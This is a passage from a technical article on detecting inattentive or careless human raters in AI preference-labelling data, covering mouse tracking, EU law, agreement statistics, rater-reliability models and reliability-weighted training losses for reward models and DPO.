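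Mouse tracking is cheaper, but it fails for some people. In the three tasks that Rzeszotarski and Kittur ran, 28 of 390 submissions (7%) had no usable log. *Do privacy assurances work?*, a study of how truthfully people report their medical history, captured complete mouse data for only 504 of 611 participants. The rest had device or network problems. If a developer treats a missing log as a sign of carelessness, raters with old computers, strict privacy settings or poor connections will lose influence over the model.

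Disability causes similar problems. A blind rater who uses a screen reader may never move the mouse, and a rater with a tremor may produce an erratic path while reading attentively. A page that reveals text only under the mouse would exclude some of these raters. Touchscreens are also a problem because a finger leaves no trail between taps.

Tracking can change how people read, too. When de Langis and colleagues piloted their blurred page, 20 of 68 participants commented on the mouse tracking. Eight were positive, and some of them felt the small window helped them focus. Seven complained that it slowed them down. *Attention Allocation for Dysphoric Information in Adults with Depression Symptoms* doubled the viewing time to 20 seconds when it replaced eye tracking with mouse tracking, because exploring a display with the mouse takes longer. A developer who uses a blurred page will therefore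 pay for more time per label, and can't assume raters would read an ordinary page the same way.

Raters who know which traces the developer records can also fake them. Rzeszotarski and Kittur merged repeated scrolling into a single event so that workers could not look busy by scrolling up and down. Software is a greater threat. Andersen (2026) said in a talk that the survey bots described in the literature rarely produce realistic mouse movements, but Westwood's survey agent already did.

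These recordings can reveal more than attention. Rzeszotarski and Kittur mention earlier research that used such logs to predict age and cognitive impairment, and the study of people with depression symptoms looked for differences in what they look at. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that companies could use gaze to infer people's preferences without their knowledge and then manipulate them. Rzeszotarski and Kittur let workers decide whether to upload their logs, which protects privacy, but careless workers may opt out.

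### What European law allows

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives people who do paid work through digital platforms the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). The directive also forbids platforms to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or to use personal data to infer health or disability. A platform that tried to detect depression from mouse movements would clearly break this rule, but it is less certain whether "psychological state" includes attentiveness.

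The directive applies to online work as well as to deliveries and taxi rides, and its rules on automated management protect self-employed workers too. It therefore probably covers a crowdworker in the EU who rates AI responses through a platform that monitors the work automatically. It does not cover raters who work outside the EU. It is less clear how the directive applies if the AI developer, rather than the platform, runs the tracking script, because the duties fall mainly on the platform.

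Raters' rights also depend on how the tracking data is used. A rater whom a platform suspends for a low attention score can demand an explanation and a human review. But there may be no decision to contest if the developer only gives the rater's labels less weight in training, with no effect on pay or access to work.

Only four member states wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of December 2, 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). For now, many raters in the EU have to rely on existing data protection and employment law.

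The EU's AI Act also bans workplace AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as eye movements, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's examples of emotions do not include attention, so software that only estimates whether a rater is reading may be legal, while software that detects boredom or frustration would be much riskier legally. The Act also treats AI as high-risk if it monitors and evaluates workers, and according to its preamble, this should include people who work through platforms. Employers must therefore tell workers about such a system before using it, and a person must oversee it.

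A fixed minimum reading time would probably not count as AI under the Act, but a model trained to recognize careless mouse movements probably would. Chatbot users who compare two answers for free are not workers, so neither set of workplace rules protects them. Data protection law still applies to recordings of what they do.

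## Can agreement with others, or with oneself, reveal inattention?

Labels contain some evidence about attention if several raters judge the same pair or one rater judges it twice. Someone who clicks at random will disagree with other raters, and with their own earlier choices, more often than someone who reads the responses. But a careful rater will also disagree more often when the two responses are close in quality.

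### Three measures of agreement

Suppose Ana and Ben each compare the same 100 pairs of responses:

| | Ben picks A | Ben picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana picks A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Ana picks B | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Their percent agreement is 70%, because they make the same choice on 40 + 30 pairs. Some of this is luck. Ana picks A half the time and Ben picks it 60% of the time, so if their choices were unrelated, they would both pick A on 30% of pairs and both pick B on 20%. Cohen's kappa measures how far they get from this chance level of 50% towards perfect agreement:

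kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same formula but pools everyone's labels before working out the chance level. Ana and Ben together pick A 55% of the time, which gives a chance level of 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 and an alpha of 0.39. Alpha also works with many raters who each label only some of the items, as is usual in crowdwork.

If the developer shuffles the two responses, each side wins about half the time. Chance agreement is then close to 50%, and both coefficients are roughly twice the percent agreement minus one, so they add no information beyond percent agreement. They are more useful when one label is much more common than the other. If two raters each mark five of 100 responses as unsafe and overlap on two, they agree on 94% of responses, but kappa is only 0.37.

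Raters of AI responses tend to have low agreement with one another. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, using a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

### A low score doesn't identify anyone

Four raters who label the same pairs might include three who read everything and always agree, and one who clicks at random. Three of the six pairings of raters would then agree 100% of the time and the other three 50% of the time, so average agreement would be 75%. Four careful raters would also average 75% on pairs where people split about 85/15. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) makes the general point that agreement coefficients do not distinguish one annotator from another.

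The next step is to calculate each rater's average agreement with the others. In the group with the random clicker, that person averages 50% and the other three average 83% each. In the group of four careful raters, everyone averages 75%.

Removing the rater with the lowest average agreement always raises the overall agreement score, whether or not that rater was careless. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) points out that this process has no natural stopping point and can continue until only one rater is left.

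### Close calls

Individual averages also become almost useless when careful people are divided. The table shows how often a careful rater agrees with another careful rater and with a random clicker, and roughly how many shared comparisons it takes to tell the two apart:

| How careful raters split | Agreement with another careful rater | Agreement with a random clicker | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
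| 80/20 | 68% | 50% | 65 |
| 60/40 | 52% | 50% | 5,350 |

The last column assumes that every pair has the same split, that the comparisons are independent, and that the developer is willing to pass 5% of random clickers and fail 10% of careful raters. The difference in agreement falls from 18 points to two, and detecting a difference nine times smaller takes about 81 times as much data.

Few raters click at random all the time. Even at an 80/20 split, telling a fully attentive rater from one who reads 80% of the items takes about 1,500 comparisons, because their agreement rates are only 3.6 percentage points apart (68.0% and 64.4%).

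Using an expert as the second rater does not remove the problem. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculated the smallest error that any audit of a rater's labels could achieve on four preference datasets. On three of them, an audit needed 100 to 500 labels per rater to reach a reasonable error, even if the auditor knew exactly what share of people preferred each response. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. Liu and colleagues note that a company that can afford to have experts check several hundred labels per rater every week could simply hire them to do the labeling.

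Comparing a rater with the majority works better than comparing them with one other person. When people split 80/20 or 60/40 between two responses, a careful rater picks the majority choice 80% or 60% of the time, and a random clicker picks it 50% of the time. If the developer knows the majority choice, about 20 comparisons are enough to tell the two raters apart at an 80/20 split, and about 210 at 60/40. The developer rarely knows it in advance, but can estimate it from the labels.

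### Estimating the answers and the raters together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patient records in which several doctors question the same patient and write down different answers. It estimates how often each doctor makes each kind of mistake, even though nobody knows the true answers.

It treats every item as having one true label, hidden from the analyst. Each rater has a table of error rates, which gives the chance of each possible response for each possible true label. The analyst starts with a guess at the true labels, often the majority vote, and then alternates between two calculations:

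1. Treat the current guesses as correct and work out each rater's error rates.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each true label.

Suppose after the first calculation Ana and Ben appear to be right 90% of the time and a third rater, Carl, 60% of the time. On one pair, Ana picks A while Ben and Carl pick B. If B is the true label, the chance of this result is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.054. If A is the true label, the chance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.036. With no other reason to favor A or B, the probability of B is 0.054 / 0.090, or 60%. When the analyst recalculates the error rates, this pair counts as 0.6 of a correct answer each for Ben and Carl and 0.4 for Ana. The analyst repeats the two calculations until the numbers stop changing.

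The most probable label can differ from the one most raters chose. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three raters choose the first label, but the model gives the second a probability of 89% because the dissenting rater is more accurate and the second label is four times as common as the first.

Raters who click at random lose their influence automatically. If a rater picks A 90% of the time whichever of the two labels is true, their answer has the same probability under either label, so it cancels out when the true label is estimated. A rater who is always wrong is still useful, because the analyst can reverse every answer.

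The method's assumptions suit medical facts better than preferences. According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), it assumes that raters behave the same way throughout, that they make errors independently, and that nothing about an item except its true label affects their responses. The last assumption treats a clear-cut pair and a close one as equally difficult if they have the same winner. A careful rater who receives mostly pairs that split raters 60/40 will therefore look much less reliable than one who receives mostly pairs that split them 80/20.

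Shared shortcuts violate the condition that errors are independent. Suppose three of five raters always pick the longer response and the other two read the responses. Because the three agree on every pair, the best-fitting estimates treat the longer response as the true label and give those three perfect reliability scores. If length is unrelated to quality, the two who read score about 50% and lose their influence.

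Some known answers can anchor the estimates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine labels from two AI classifiers, starting it with 400 human labels. For preferences, the known answers would come from gold questions and have the same weaknesses.

### A model of raters who sometimes don't look

A Dawid–Skene table shows that a rater makes mistakes but not why. Hovy and colleagues built a model, MACE, with a specific explanation: on each item, the rater either gives the true label or ignores the item and follows a personal habit, such as always choosing the first option. With two options, this gives

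P(label = A) = ηt + (1 − η)s

where t is 1 if A is the true label and 0 if it isn't, and s is the chance that the rater's habit produces A. This is the earlier formula for careless raters with a shortcut, except that t has replaced p, the chance that an attentive rater picks A. MACE estimates η and s for every rater along with the true labels.

Hovy and colleagues tested it on three MTurk language tasks for which experts had supplied correct answers. They measured how well several scores correlated with the share of items each worker got right:

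| Score | Does one sentence imply another? | Which event came first? | Which meaning does a word have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| MACE, basic version | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| MACE, assuming most workers either try or don't | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Kappa failed on the word-meaning task because nearly everyone correctly chose from the same few labels, which raised the agreement expected by chance. MACE ranked workers much better, but this improved the final labels only slightly. Its labels were 93%, 94% and 99% accurate, compared with 90%, 93% and 99% for a simple majority vote.

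These tasks have right answers, and MACE relies on that. It assumes that anyone who looks at an item gets it right, which Hovy and colleagues admit is unrealistic even for MTurk. With preferences, this assumption makes MACE count honest disagreement as inattention. On pairs where raters split 80/20, a rater who reads everything carefully picks the majority's choice 80% of the time. An η of 0.6 produces that rate, so MACE would estimate that this rater ignored 40% of the items. On 60/40 pairs, the same rater would get an η of 0.2.

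A developer could correct for this by using p instead of t, but would then need to know how divided people are on each pair.

### Why careful raters of AI responses disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, which has three to five labels per pair. They counted a pair as divided if raters chose different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who considered it significantly better.

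The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded every cause they could see. These were some of the most common:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| One response is longer or more detailed | 38% | 44% |
| Different formatting, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| The prompt allows more than one interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Different taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
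| A response contains errors | 14% | 24% |

Attentive people could easily prefer either response in one MultiPref pair, where a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists things to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their evidence shows that most pairs of responses that raters disagreed about differ in ways that could reasonably lead to disagreement, but not that those differences caused it. They examined the responses, not how the raters behaved, and none of their ten categories covers a rater who didn't read the responses. If one person reads both answers and prefers the shorter one, while another clicks on the longer one without reading, the pair still counts as a disagreement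 about length.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the gap between an ordinary reward model's scores for two responses doesn't reveal whether people disagree about them. Bradley–Terry models scored a divided pair closer together than an undivided one only 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Models trained to predict the spread of opinion as well as the average reached 62% and 65%. That is still too inaccurate to supply the p that a developer needs to tell a careful dissenter from a careless rater.

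### Asking the same rater twice

Liu and colleagues therefore propose comparing raters with themselves. The developer repeats some pairs in a rater's work and counts how often the two choices match. This doesn't penalize raters for holding firm opinions that others don't share.

Their model gives the chance of a match as

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

When shown the same pair twice, a rater who clicks at random repeats their first answer half the time, while one who reads repeats it with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for some wavering. If δ = 0.1, a fully attentive rater repeats their answer 95% of the time and one with η = 0.8 does so 86% of the time. With the same error rates as before, about 100 repeated pairs would be enough to tell these two raters apart, whereas checking agreement with another rater would take 1,500 comparisons at an 80/20 split.

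Liu and colleagues calculated that self-consistency would usually beat even the best possible expert audit, especially on a dataset where most pairs are close. It also avoids paying experts, although the company has to pay for the repeated labels. However, the advantage depends on δ being small, and they chose the values of δ for this comparison themselves.

The size of δ depends on why people split. Suppose raters choose A 60% of the time. If each person has a firm view, attentive raters will nearly always match their own earlier choice, and repeating the pair works well. But if everyone finds the two responses almost equal and picks A with 60% probability, an attentive rater matches their own earlier choice only 52% of the time, so δ is 0.96. Self-consistency is then no better than agreement with another person. The inconsistent scores in PRISM suggest that some raters do waver like this.

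The formula also assumes that a rater who reads a pair the first time reads it the second time. If lapses are independent, the rater reads the pair both times with probability η², which replaces η in the formula. With η = 0.8 and no wavering, the rater's two answers then match 82% of the time instead of 90%. A developer who applied the original formula to that 82% would estimate η at 0.64 instead of 0.8.

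Memory could have the opposite effect, because a rater who recognizes a pair can repeat the earlier choice without rereading the pair. This may be a minor problem if the repeats are far apart. Most participants in Wu's experiment did not object when the page showed them the response they had just rejected.

The most serious weakness is that any fixed rule is perfectly consistent. Someone who always picks the longer response will pick the same one every time the pair returns, so the formula gives an η of 1. This table compares several kinds of raters on pairs where people split 80/20. It assumes that length is unrelated to which response people prefer, and that the developer swaps the two sides when a pair returns:

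| What the rater does | Agreement with a careful rater | Agreement with own earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and has firm opinions | 68% | 100% |
| Reads but picks the more popular response only 80% of the time on every pair | 68% | 68% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks on the left | 50% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer response | 50% | 100% |
| Copies a chatbot that always picks the more popular response | 80% | 100% |

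Swapping the positions of the two responses exposes a rater who always clicks on the left. A developer can detect a rater who always picks the longer response only by looking at both columns, and not at all if most people prefer long responses. A rater who copies a chatbot agrees with themselves as often as the most consistent human (second column) and with others more often than any careful human (first column), because the chatbot's choice is always the majority one.

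A developer can test for the length rule by changing a response's length when showing a pair again, for instance by adding a few sentences that add no information to the response the rater rejected. If that response is now the longer one and the rater switches to it, the rater was probably going by length, because padding rarely gives an attentive reader a reason to switch.

### Patterns across a rater's answers

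Survey researchers also look for suspicious patterns across a whole set of answers. The simplest is a long run of the same option. If responses are shuffled, a careful rater's sequence of left and right choices should look about as irregular as coin flips. Long runs can still happen by chance. In 1,000 comparisons, a careful rater has about a 62% chance of choosing the same side ten or more times in a row. The chance of a run of 20 or more is only about one in 1,000, so it is a much more reliable warning sign.

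Surveys often ask nearly the same question twice, or ask it once in reverse, and contradictory answers suggest carelessness. The closest equivalent for preferences is a cycle, in which a rater prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. Raters should normally avoid cycles. Someone clicking at random produces them on a quarter of triples, but someone who always picks the longer response never does.

One statistic for how unusual a person's answers are is their correlation with the average answer to each question. Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis (2026), in *Learning to Pay Attention*, explain that a correlation near zero or negative suggests random or incoherent answers. In preference data, this correlation is just another way to measure agreement with the majority.

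Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis looked for inattentive people without adding attention checks. They trained models on all the answers to a survey to learn which answers usually go together, then flagged the people whose answers fitted worst. Some of the models were autoencoders, neural networks that compress a person's answers into a few numbers and try to reconstruct them. Ignoring the worst-fitting 10–15% of people during training made the autoencoders better at detection, because they no longer learned to reproduce careless answers. The most consistently successful model was a Chow–Liu tree, which links the questions into a branching chain according to how well they predict each other and calculates the probability of each person's full set of answers.

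They tested the models on nine public surveys that still included inattentive respondents. In eight of them, a person counted as inattentive after failing attention checks. The ninth, of high-school students, had no checks, so implausible answers served instead. These are the tree's results on six of the surveys. The ranking score is the chance that the tree rates a random inattentive person as more suspicious than a random attentive one, so 0.50 is guessing:

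| Survey topic | Respondents | Inattentive | Ranking score | Share caught when flagging that many people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 308 | 6 | 0.88 | 50% |
| Political attitudes | 2,725 | 975 | 0.80 | 69% |
| High-school students' lives | 14,765 | 230 | 0.75 | 8% |
| Changes in public opinion | 1,036 | 60 | 0.61 | 45% |
| MTurk workers' finances | 2,277 | 248 | 0.57 | 21% |
| COVID-19 headlines | 853 | 686 | 0.53 | 80% |

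The best score rests on only six inattentive people. The 80% for the headlines survey is no better than random selection would achieve, because 80% of its respondents had failed at least one check. In the student survey, the 230 most suspicious people included only about 18 of the 230 the researchers were looking for. Some of these failures may be due to the attention checks, which are unreliable, rather than to poor detection.

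Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis found that detection worked best in surveys with many overlapping questions, where one answer helps to predict another. Preference datasets rarely have this overlap, because raters usually see different pairs and a choice between two poems does little to predict a choice between two computer programs. A developer could give every rater the same few dozen related comparisons, but would have to pay for labels that add little to the training data.

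The models can also flag an unusual person as careless. Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis argue that a minority with coherent views will still form a pattern that an autoencoder can learn. This argument is weaker for a small minority, or for a tree that scores people by how common their answers are. To illustrate the tree, they invent a survey of teenagers in which a tall, heavy, older boy in high school is about 13 times as probable as a short, heavy, younger girl in high school, though the girl may have answered every question truthfully. They recommend that a person review the flagged responses before anyone excludes them.

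## How is evidence of attentiveness turned into a weight?

Suppose a developer has used gold questions, repeated pairs or reading traces to estimate η for every rater. The estimate can affect training only through the loss, the number that training minimizes. In ordinary Bradley–Terry training, the loss is the sum of −log σ(g) over all the labels, where g is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. DPO uses the same formula with its own scores, so each method below works for both.

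### Four loss functions

| Method | Loss for one label |
|---|---|
| Hard cutoff at c | −log σ(g) if η ≥ c, otherwise 0 |
| Weight | −η log σ(g) |
| Temperature | −log σ(βg) |
| Random answering | −log[ησ(g) + (1 − η)/2] |

A hard cutoff filters out raters whose estimated η is below c. If c = 0.5, a rater with an estimated η of 0.49 gets no weight, while one with an estimate of 0.51 gets full weight.

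A weight avoids that jump. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each rater's loss by a reliability score, which could combine the rater's consistency over time, across rewordings, when the responses swap places, and between related items. Someone who clicks at random repeats an earlier choice half the time, so using raw consistency as the weight would leave random labels with half their influence. The weight should be zero for random clicking, as η is.

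The temperature method multiplies the score gap by an inverse temperature, β, for each rater, as in the earlier model of a rater who skims. The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues describes β as a measure of reliability or expertise, so a low β can reflect poor skill as well as inattention. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) tests several ranking methods with a similar parameter, which gives more influence to raters whose comparisons are more precise.

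The random-answering loss comes from the two-mode formula for attentiveness.

### One pair under each method

If careful raters pick A 80% of the time on a pair, the correct gap is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Suppose half the labels come from these raters and half from raters with η = 0.2, who pick A 56% of the time. If the developer pools all the labels, A wins 68% of them and the gap is 0.75.

Weighting the careless labels by 0.2 gives

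(0.80 + 0.2 × 0.56) / (1 + 0.2) = 0.76

and a gap of 1.15. Filtering leaves only the careful labels and recovers 1.39. The random-answering loss also recovers 1.39, because a gap of that size predicts both the 80% and the 56%.

Down-weighting reduces the error but can't remove it, because it still treats every careless label as a sincere choice. The careless labels keep pulling the estimate towards 56%, but less strongly. More labels from the same mix of raters would not help. If every rater had an η of 0.6, weighting would have no effect, since giving every label a weight of 0.6 leaves A's share at 68%.

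The random-answering loss works because it discounts a rater's labels unequally. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, use it in a ranking method called BBQ, which calculates the chance that a given label came from a real judgment:

ηy / (ηy + (1 − η)/2)

Here y is the Bradley–Terry probability of the option the rater chose. For a careless rater in the example, the weight is 29% if the rater picked A and 9% if the rater picked B. Out of 100 labels from such raters, the 56 for A therefore count as 16 and the 44 for B count as 4, which restores the 80/20 split. A flat weight of 0.2 would count them as 11.2 and 8.8.

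The next table adds two situations. In the first, the pair is easy, and 99% of careful raters pick A. In the second, careless raters who aren't reading pick the longer response, B, nine times in ten instead of choosing at random. The table uses a temperature of β = 0.174, which reproduces the 56% on the original pair.

| Method | 80/20 pair, random clicks | 99/1 pair, random clicks | 80/20 pair, careless raters favor longer response |
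|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gap | 1.39 | 4.60 | 1.39 |
| Pool all labels | 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.08 |
| Weight of 0.2 | 1.15 | 2.51 | 0.88 |
| Temperature of 0.174 | 1.39 | 3.84 | 1.08 |
| Random answering, η = 0.2 | 1.39 | 4.60 | 1.12 |
| Filter | 1.39 | 4.60 | 1.39 |

The temperature method underestimates the gap on the easy pair because it predicts that these raters will get obvious cases right 69% of the time, but they do so only 60% of the time.

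Filtering is the only method that still works when careless raters share a shortcut, because it assumes nothing about how people choose when they aren't reading. However, the developer has to know which raters are careless.

### The same allowance for everyone

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built random answering into one of the early reward models. They trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on contractors' choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Their reward model assumed a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random, which amounts to η = 0.9 for everyone:

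P(label = A) = 0.9σ(gap) + 0.05

They reasoned that people have a constant chance of making an error, even when one clip is far better than the other. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model does not allow for this. When two clips' scores differ by 5, it predicts that only about one choice in 150 will favor the lower-scored clip, so a single slip pushes the scores with strength 0.99 out of a possible 1. With the 10% allowance, the same slip pushes them with strength 0.11.

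A shared allowance can correct the scores without identifying any careless rater. In the worked example, the average η is 0.6. A developer who knew only this average could apply it to every label and correct the 68% to 0.5 + 0.18/0.6 = 80%. But the developer would need about twice as many labels to reach the same precision as one who knew which raters were careless.

The correction is also sensitive to the assumed value of η. At 0.5 instead of 0.6, the same 68% would become 86%, and the gap would be 1.82 instead of 1.39. If careful raters really did split 68/32, any correction would turn a mild preference into a strong one. Filtering and weighting can't exaggerate a preference in this way.

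*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compares two DPO methods that also assume a single error rate but use it in opposite directions, conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO). An average η of 0.6 is equivalent to flipping 20% of the labels. cDPO mixes 20% of the opposite label into each label, which moves A's share from 68% to 61% and shrinks the gap further, to 0.44. rDPO subtracts the expected effect of the flips, which restores A's share to 80%. cDPO protects against overconfidence, but it doesn't undo the effect of careless raters on the scores.

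### Crowd-BT: a separate estimate for each rater

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, wanted to rank items such as documents from crowdworkers' comparisons. In their method, Crowd-BT, each rater has a quality q, the chance of reporting the true preference rather than its opposite:

P(label = A) = qσ(gap) + (1 − q)σ(−gap)

Since σ(−gap) = 1 − σ(gap), we can rewrite this as

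P(label = A) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)σ(gap)

Now let η = 2q − 1. Then 1 − q = (1 − η)/2, and the formula becomes

P(label = A) = 1/2 + η(σ(gap) − 1/2)

A rater with η = 0.2 in the attentiveness formula has q = 0.6 in Crowd-BT. In Crowd-BT, this rater forms a preference on every pair and reports the opposite 40% of the time, while in the attentiveness formula they read a fifth of the pairs and flip a coin on the rest. Both descriptions give the same probability for each label, so preference data alone cannot show which is right.

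At q = 0.5, a rater's labels have no effect on the scores. Below 0.5, η is negative, and Crowd-BT treats the rater's choices as reversed. Chen and colleagues meant this for people who are malicious or have misunderstood the instructions. But a careful rater who consistently prefers what most people reject would also get a negative η, and Crowd-BT would count this person's votes for B as evidence for A. For preference data, it is therefore safer to set negative values of η to zero.

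Crowd-BT estimates the scores and each rater's quality, q, together by repeatedly fitting one while holding the other fixed. The starting point matters because reversing all the scores and replacing every q with 1 − q would fit the labels equally well. Chen and colleagues recommend starting with q = 1 for everyone if most raters are good, or with each rater's accuracy on gold questions if many are not. As with the Dawid–Skene method, q measures agreement with the inferred answer, not attention alone.

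### What filtering wastes

Statisticians measure how much a label reveals about p, the share of careful raters who prefer A, by its Fisher information. For a rater who picks A with probability P, this is

η² / (P(1 − P))

The more total information the labels contain, the more precisely they determine p. On the 80/20 pair, a careful label contains 1/(0.8 × 0.2) = 6.25 units of information. A label from a rater with η = 0.2 contains 0.04/(0.56 × 0.44) = 0.16 units, or 2.6% as much. Discarding 1,000 such labels therefore loses as much information as discarding 26 careful ones.

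At η = 0.6 a label is worth 26% of a careful one, so discarding 1,000 of them wastes the equivalent of about 265 careful labels. The value also depends on the pair:

| Rater | 50/50 pair | 80/20 pair | 99/1 pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.2 | 4% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| η = 0.6 | 36% | 26% | 2.2% |

Careless labels are least informative on easy pairs. If careful raters almost never choose B, a careful rater's vote for B is very informative, but a vote for B from someone who often doesn't look at the pair is probably a random click.

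A developer gets this value only by using the right loss. Suppose the worked example has 500 careful and 500 careless labels. If the developer drops the careless labels, the estimate of p has a typical random error of 1.8 percentage points. Weighting them by 0.2 instead shifts the estimate by four points, so including them does more harm than good. It makes sense to drop raters near η = 0.2 and keep those near 0.6, using a random-answering loss, if the developer can estimate η well enough to tell the two groups apart.

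### Votes weighted by log-odds

Some projects collect several labels per pair and combine them into one before training. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) builds on a result that Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. If raters make errors independently, and each has a known probability a of being right, then the most accurate vote gives each rater a weight of

log(a / (1 − a))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who is right half the time gets zero. One 90% rater therefore outvotes five 60% raters, but not six.

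If we treat the majority's preference as the right answer on the 80/20 pair, a careful rater's vote has a weight of 1.39 and a careless rater's has 0.24, or 17% as much. This is much higher than the 2.6% in the information calculation because the two percentages measure different things. The 17% is how far a careless vote should tip a decision compared with a careful one, while the 2.6% determines how many careless labels it takes to replace a careful one. A developer who used a voting weight in a training loss, or a training weight in a vote, would be using the wrong number.

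Like the Dawid–Skene method, the formula breaks down if raters share a shortcut.

### Raters with few labels

The log-odds formula also assumes that the developer knows each rater's accuracy. A rater who gets five out of five gold questions right has an estimated accuracy of 100%, and therefore an infinite weight.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. Suppose raters average 95% on gold questions that a fully attentive person always gets right. The developer can start every rater with 20 imaginary questions, 19 of them answered correctly. A rater who then gets four out of five real questions right has a score of 23/25, or 92%, which gives η = 0.84. Without shrinkage the estimate would be 0.60. If the rater's total on real questions later reaches 80 out of 100, the score becomes 99/120 and η falls to 0.65, because the real answers outweigh the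 imaginary ones.

Shrinkage protects careful raters from bad luck, but it also inflates η for careless raters who leave early. A random clicker who gets five out of ten right has an η of 0.60 under this rule, although the correct value is zero.

For a single label, the developer can put the shrunken average into the random-answering loss. This works because the chance that a rater picks A is linear in η. If a rater's η is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, that chance is the same as for a rater whose η is known to be 0.6.

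BBQ uses the same kind of imaginary evidence. Aczel and colleagues tested it on people's comparisons of 28 image-compression models, repeatedly drawing a new random sample of the raters. With all raters included, BBQ ranked the official leaderboard's best model first 99% of the time, compared with 85% for Crowd-BT and 75% for a method that ignored differences between raters. Aczel and colleagues think Crowd-BT did worse because most crowdworkers had made fewer than 40 comparisons, too few to estimate their quality reliably. Among raters who had passed a screening, all three methods ranked that model first at least 97% of the time.

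The advantage was limited to finding the best model, since the three methods' full rankings matched the leaderboard about equally well. The screening tested color vision, contrast sensitivity and display quality, so the experiment supports modeling reliability in general rather than attention in particular. Two of the researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the data collection.

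### Attention that varies by item

One number per rater can't describe someone who reads the short pairs and skims the long ones. The survey by Liu and colleagues makes the same criticism of β, since a rater may be much less reliable on some kinds of prompts than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* lets the chance of a wrong label vary by item and mentions distraction as one cause of wrong labels. A developer could similarly predict η for each label from the length of the text, the response time and how long the rater had been working.

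The label itself says little about whether the rater was paying attention to that pair. Luo and colleagues prove a limit for a simplified case in which a label is equally likely to be genuine or flipped, and the true gap is known. Even the best possible method then misjudges the label with probability

1 / (1 + e^|gap|)

This is 50% for a tie, 20% for a gap of 1.39 and 12% for a gap of 2. In practice the developer doesn't know the true gap either.

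RW-DPO, a method from Luo and colleagues, gives each label its own weight. A label keeps its full weight unless it conflicts strongly with the model's current preferences, in which case the method reduces its weight or, in extreme cases, reverses the label. When Luo and colleagues flipped 10–30% of the labels in a language-model experiment, at most half of the labels that RW-DPO flagged had been flipped. A developer who treated these flags as signs of inattention would therefore often be wrong, and a careful rater with unusual preferences would have many labels flagged.

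### When long or hard pairs lose weight

Suppose every rater reads short pairs carefully (η = 1) but reads only a fifth of the long ones (η = 0.2). Half the pairs are long, so each rater's average η is 0.6. Careful raters would split 80/20 on both kinds. The table shows the gap that each method gives if we fit short and long pairs separately:

| Method | Short pairs | Long pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gap | 1.39 | 1.39 |
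| No correction | 1.39 | 0.24 |
| Weight each label by its own η | 1.39 | 0.24 |
| Random answering, η = 0.6 for every label | No limit | 0.41 |
| Random answering, separate η for each length | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Weighting doesn't help the long pairs, because all their labels have the same low weight and there are no careful labels to count for more. Using a single η per rater makes things worse for the short pairs. A rater with an η of 0.6 could pick A at most 80% of the time, so when raters do pick A 80% of the time, the estimated chance of sincerely preferring B falls to zero and the estimated gap between A and B grows without limit.

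A real reward model learns from both kinds of pairs, and weighting changes the balance between them. With 1,000 labels of each kind, the short pairs' share of the total weight rises from 50% to 83%. If the developer instead discarded every label with an η below 0.5, no long pairs would remain. The reward model would then score long responses using what it had learned from short ones, which may never contain an invented reference or a mistake in the tenth paragraph.

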